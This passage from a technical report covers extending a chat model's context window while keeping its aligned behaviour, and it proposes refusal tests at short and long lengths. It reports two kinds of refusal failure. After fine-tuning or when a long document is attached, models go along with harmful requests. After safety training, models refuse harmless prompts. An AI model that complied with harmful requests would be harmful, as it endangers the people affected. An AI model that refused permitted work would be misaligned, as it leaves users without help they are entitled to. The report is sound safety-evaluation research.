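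This order requires doing all of the alignment after extension. For Instella, that meant about 2.9 million fine-tuning examples, 150,000 preference pairs and 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning on instructions, followed by a further round of distillation. A company that starts from someone else's finished chat model seldom has the data to repeat those stages. Even if it had the data, the new model's answers would differ from the old one's in many small ways.

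Extending the finished chat model avoids that expense but risks damaging its aligned behaviour, as the falling MMLU scores of Gradient AI's models suggest. The format of the training data also matters a good deal. When the vision-language researchers extended their model by training it to transcribe whole documents, its average score on questions about long documents fell from 50.6 to 33.2. Training on another 5 billion tokens of ordinary instruction data raised it to 53.8. Training on document questions from the start gave 55.7 to 56.9 without the extra stage.

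Splitting the extension into several smaller steps doesn't seem to help. When Dong and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B from 8K to 32K in one step, the model kept 95.7% of its MMLU score. When they extended it to 16K and then to 32K, with the same final RoPE base, it kept 93.8%. The two-step model had trained on twice as many tokens, which may account for the difference. After two more doublings, to 128K, it kept 88.3%.

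### Losing the long window in later training

Later training can also damage the long-context ability that the extension added. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes extending the Super model to 1M tokens and then training it on software engineering with 65.4 billion tokens, in sequences of 256K. Its RULER score at 1M fell from 79.9 to 33.5. A short repair stage raised it to 81.0, using the same recipe as the original extension but 9 billion tokens instead of 35 billion.

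The drop is surprising because 256K is a long context, and many of the training texts were whole code repositories. The mixture also contained 20% pretraining data and 5% data from the long-context phase. But no sequence was longer than 256K, so the model was not trained on longer distances in this stage. The learning rate was about twice the final rate of pretraining, which probably made the drop worse.

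If training at a quarter of the window can do this much damage, preference training at 4K after the extension might undo part of an extension to 128K, although alignment usually involves far fewer tokens and lower learning rates. NVIDIA fine-tuned the Super model on packed sequences of up to 524,288 tokens, including documents and agent records made for long-context training. A company should run RULER at the full window length after every later stage, including small updates such as a patch to the model's refusals.

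### Combining these methods with a constraint

Dong and colleagues' experiments include a useful test of replay with and without a constraint. They trained Llama-3-8B twice on exactly the same mixture of long and short text, once with the ordinary loss and once with LongReD. These averages leave out the group of reading tests, where replay alone broke the model's answers:

- 53.0 for the original model
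- 48.5 after training on long text only
- 48.7 after training on the mixture
- 52.9 after training on the mixture with LongReD

Training on the short text alone did almost nothing for these abilities, but also using that text to keep the model's hidden states close to the original's, measured by cosine similarity, recovered nearly all of what had been lost. A KL penalty on short prompts might behave differently. The result still suggests that a company with short text should use it to constrain the model as well as for next-token training.

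Instella's developers used a KL term with a frozen earlier model, but they did so for instruction-following and after extending the context window. Reinforcement learning on instructions with checkable constraints had raised the model's IFEval score from 77.1 to 84.1 but lowered its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 73.2 to 65.2. The developers returned to the model from before that stage and trained it on its own answers to a mixture of prompts. A KL term pulled it towards the model that reinforcement learning had produced on instruction prompts, and kept it close to a frozen copy of its starting point on all other prompts. The final model scored 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME.

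A company could use this design for context extension. It would first extend a copy of its chat model without trying to preserve behaviour on short inputs. Then it would train a second copy, with the extended model as the teacher on long documents and the original as the teacher on short prompts. The loss on short prompts is essentially the KL penalty, but with the policy as the first argument of the divergence.

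LongPO uses a KL-based loss and extends the context window after alignment, since Chen and colleagues started from finished chat models. Their preference pairs all come from long documents, so the results don't show whether replay would have prevented the small drops in Qwen's short-context performance. Merging is easy to add, since it only requires averaging the LongPO model's weights with the original's and rerunning the tests.

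Mixture-of-experts models usually have a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the sub-networks. Its settings suit the high learning rates of pretraining, and leaving it on during preference training can harm the model. When Instella's developers left it on during DPO, the model's accuracy fell below its level before DPO, and the first-choice sub-network changed for 54% of tokens. When they turned it off, the first choice changed for only 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the model. LongPO also uses a very low learning rate, so it could cause the same problem in a mixture-of-experts model.

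### Choosing for a particular model

A developer that still has its pretraining and alignment data can extend the base model and then align it. It should give perhaps a tenth of the extension training to 4K sequences, weighted towards mathematics and code, and keep some long examples in every later stage. This approach takes the most computation. It makes sense for a new model because users have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

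The company with the 32K chat model has promised to keep the old answers, so it should extend the chat model itself. It probably lacks the original training data, but it can substitute the original model's answers to a broad set of short prompts. These answers can serve both as replay data and as the samples for a KL penalty. Replay alone did little in Dong and colleagues' mixture, so the pilot should include a run with the penalty from the beginning.

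If computation is scarce, merging is the first thing to try. The company can average an extended model with the original at $\lambda$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and test all three in a day or two. The next option is to train only the attention layers. This saves memory because they hold about a sixth of the weights in a model like Llama-3-8B, and the optimizer needs memory only for the weights it updates.

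The choice of method depends on how large a drop in short-context scores the company can accept. If it can accept a loss of about a point, training on long questions and answers with a modest share of short data may be enough. If its limit is a few tenths of a point, it will probably also need a constraint on short prompts. If it can't accept any change, it should keep serving short inputs from the original weights.

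## Testing refusals and other safety behaviour at both lengths

The company also promised its customers that the new model would decline the same requests as the old one. Published work on context extension gives little evidence about whether refusals stay the same. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same five short tests, from MMLU to MT-Bench. *SoLoPO* used MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, IFEval and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks). These ten tests measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. None is designed to test refusals or honesty, so a model that had stopped refusing altogether could still do well on all of them.

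Chen and colleagues didn't test their released Qwen model on mathematics. When the *SoLoPO* team did, the model scored 32.32 on MATH, compared with 36.86 for the original, although its IFEval score had risen from 74.22 to 76.49. Its refusals could have changed just as much without anyone noticing.

The company needs to know whether the extended model still refuses short harmful requests, both on their own and when they come with a long document, because a model can do well in one case and badly in the other.

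### Refusals of short requests after harmless training

Researchers have known since 2024 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to Qi and colleagues and to He and colleagues, then measure the effect on a much larger scale, in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that a model went along with, rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

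The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, raised harmful compliance in all 21 runs that used small added weights on the seven standard models, by a median of 22 points. School mathematics problems raised it in only 3 of 21 runs, all on the same model. Fine-tuning all the weights weakened refusals more, and harmful compliance in those runs ended between 41% and 84%. Final harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

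Mathematics data isn't always safe, however. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after fine-tuning on these mathematics problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in the same model after fine-tuning on the same problems. The details of the training evidently matter as well as the data.

LongPO's data resemble Alpaca more than mathematics problems, because they consist of open questions with helpful prose answers. The rough limit on how far LongPO moved Mistral's weights was about 0.0028, compared with 0.004 by the same calculation for the runs that fine-tuned all the weights. LongPO may still weaken refusals less, because the model wrote the answers itself and most of the training text is ordinary documents. But the low learning rate alone does not justify assuming that refusals survive.

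There seem to be no published refusal rates for a chat model before and after context extension, so the size of the effect is unknown.

To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the others.

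So the models still contained the information that a request is harmful, but they refused less often. A quick test, such as a multiple-choice question about whether a request is harmful, might therefore show no change in a model that now answers the request, so the company has to let the model write its reply.

The probe could still be useful for monitoring a run. Among versions of the same model, those with lower separation just before the answer tended to comply with harmful requests more often, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. Measuring the separation takes one pass over each request and no written answer. But a new RoPE base changes the hidden states by itself, and nobody has tested the probe on an extended model. The company should check it against real refusal rates on a few saved checkpoints before relying on it.

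Refusals can also become too frequent. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) notes that models which refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training made two models of seven and eight billion parameters resist over 90% of harmful prompts, but the rejection rate for harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both errors together, counting harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

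### The same requests with a long document attached

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,543 requests that could lead to an unsafe answer, each with a related document. The documents average 5,424 words, which fits easily in a 32K window. They gave 16 models each request alone, with the document before it, and with the document after it. A group of three language-model graders judged whether each answer was safe, and an answer could be safe without being a refusal. The group agreed with human labels on 92% of a test sample.

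The long score is stricter than the short score because it counts a request as safe only if both versions with the document got safe answers. To correct for this, the last column gives the highest possible average safety rate across the two positions, which is $(1+s)/2$ when a share $s$ of requests is safe in both.

| Model | Safe without the document | Safe in both positions | Highest possible average of the two positions |
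|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.6% | 19.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.2% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 56.2% |

The stricter scoring could in principle explain nearly all of the drop for Claude and Mistral, but not for Qwen and Llama. Even in the most favourable case, Qwen's safety rate fell by 17 points when a document was present, and the true drop is probably much larger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is one of the two models that Chen and colleagues extended. Its short-context safety didn't fully carry over even to documents inside its original window, so an extended model could preserve the original's behaviour perfectly and still be unsafe with documents.

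Lu and colleagues found that safety depended on the content of the added text as well as its length. The four models they tested were least safe when the text was related to the request. As the text grew, the two Llama models became steadily less safe, while the two GPT-4o models changed sharply with the first 500 words and little after that.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs using AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks that a model carries out with simulated tools, such as a search engine. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, to keep difficulty from affecting the results. They then added 1K to 200K tokens of padding, which was random tokens, fiction, related articles or other task descriptions.

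With random padding after the task, refusals of harmful tasks moved in different directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% without padding and about 40% at 200K.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell steeply. The abstract puts the rate at 200K at about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the original rate.
- GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths, then more as it approached its 128K limit.

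These models are more than a year old, and their exact rates matter less than the lack of a common pattern. Without one, a company can't predict from other models whether its own will refuse more or less often at 128K.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change is about safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on *harmless* tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that no longer follows its instructions may refuse for no good reason, or fail to carry out a harmful task because it is confused. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They also couldn't separate the models' own behaviour from filters the providers may have added. Sometimes a model refused only after it had used a tool, which is too late if the first step does harm.

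### Whether short safety training is enough

A different project, also called *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; not the team behind *LongVPO*), tested whether training on short safety data makes models safe on long inputs. The researchers built about 17,000 training examples, averaging 40.9K tokens, in which the model responds safely to a request with a long context. They also made a short version with the same requests and answers but no long context. They fine-tuned two chat models on equal parts of safety data and general long-context data. The table shows how often the models picked the safe answer on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with contexts of up to 32K tokens.

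| Safety data, mixed with general long data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Short version of LongSafety | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety data with general long data is not enough for long-context safety. The two standard safety sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, did achieve very little. But the short version of their own data produced more than 60% of the long version's gain in both models, so the choice of requests seems to matter at least as much as the length. I think safety partly carries over from short inputs to long ones, and some long examples are needed for the rest.

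Training on long inputs can also improve refusals on short ones, provided the long inputs include requests the model should refuse. On SALAD-Bench, a short-context test with prompts designed to be hard to refuse, Qwen scored 7.3 originally, 14.7 after training on the short version and 35.7 after training on the long one. Llama showed the same pattern.

The main weakness of these results is the multiple-choice format. Later work suggests the problem is not solved. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-tuned versions of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model responded safely whenever a long input stated the harmful request, but less reliably when they had to infer it. The same tuning raised refusals of harmless short prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

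### Could short-to-long pairs carry refusals?

The LongPO procedure could in principle teach a model to refuse on long inputs. If the original model refused a harmful request on its own but complied when the same request came with a long document, the refusal would be the chosen answer and the compliance the rejected one. Such pairs should be easy to find. In the results of Lu and colleagues, the original Qwen model responded safely without the document but unsafely with it, in at least one position, on at least 57.5% of requests (76.6 − 19.1). No published experiment has trained a model on such pairs.

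Chen and colleagues filtered "censored" answers out of their data. Simply removing that filter and training on refusals as chosen answers would teach the model to refuse harmless questions about long documents. Few of their questions about books, papers and code were probably harmful, so most of the refusals would be needless, such as declining to discuss a murder in a crime novel.

The company should instead add safety pairs built from a list of harmful requests. It should add about as many pairs with harmless requests that look alarming, where the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. A grader should check each pair, since the original model doesn't always answer the short version correctly. The company should also include the same requests, with the original model's correct responses, among the prompts for a KL penalty on short inputs.

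These pairs work only when the request itself is harmful. Sometimes a passage in the document makes an otherwise harmless request harmful. If the excerpt omits that passage, the pair will be mislabelled, as with the amended lease. Such cases need examples labelled by a grader who has read the whole document.

LongPO's data could also make the model less honest. The document nearly always contains an answer, and a rejected answer may say that it doesn't, as in the lease example. Thousands of such pairs could teach the model that "the document doesn't say" is a bad answer, and it might then invent a clause when a customer asks about one that isn't there. The company could counter this by pairing some documents with questions taken from other documents, so that the correct answer is that the text doesn't say.

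### A minimal test set

The smallest useful test gives the model harmful and harmless requests, each at short and long length, before and after training. XSTest is a convenient starting point, with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. The company can make the long versions by attaching a document to each prompt. The table gives the target for the extended model in each case.

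| Request | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses as often as the original model | Refuses as often as the original model does on the short input |
| Harmless | Answers as often as the original model | Answers as often as the original model does on the short input |

The original model's results at 8K and 32K are still worth recording because they show whether training narrowed or widened the gap between short and long inputs. At 128K, far beyond the original's window, its results are a poor target.

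A few details affect the result:

- *Documents.* Some should relate to the request and some should not. Each request should appear both before and after its document, with separate scores for the two positions.
- *Labels.* Cao and colleagues had graders sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. Without the last category, a model that produces nonsense at 128K looks safe.
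- *Size.* If 10% of responses switch between refusing and complying, 200 harmful requests can reliably detect a change of about 6 points, and 500 can detect about 4.
- *Timing.* In the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had made 9 of its eventual 22 points of increase after an eighth of the training. The first saved copies are therefore worth testing.
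- *Honesty.* A hundred questions that the document doesn't answer, at both lengths, would show whether the model has started to invent answers.

If customers use the model with tools, the company should add some simulated tasks and record whether each refusal comes before the model's first action. Running all 450 XSTest prompts at 128K with the document in one position would take less than four hours at the LongPO paper's training speed, so the company can repeat the test on every model it considers releasing.
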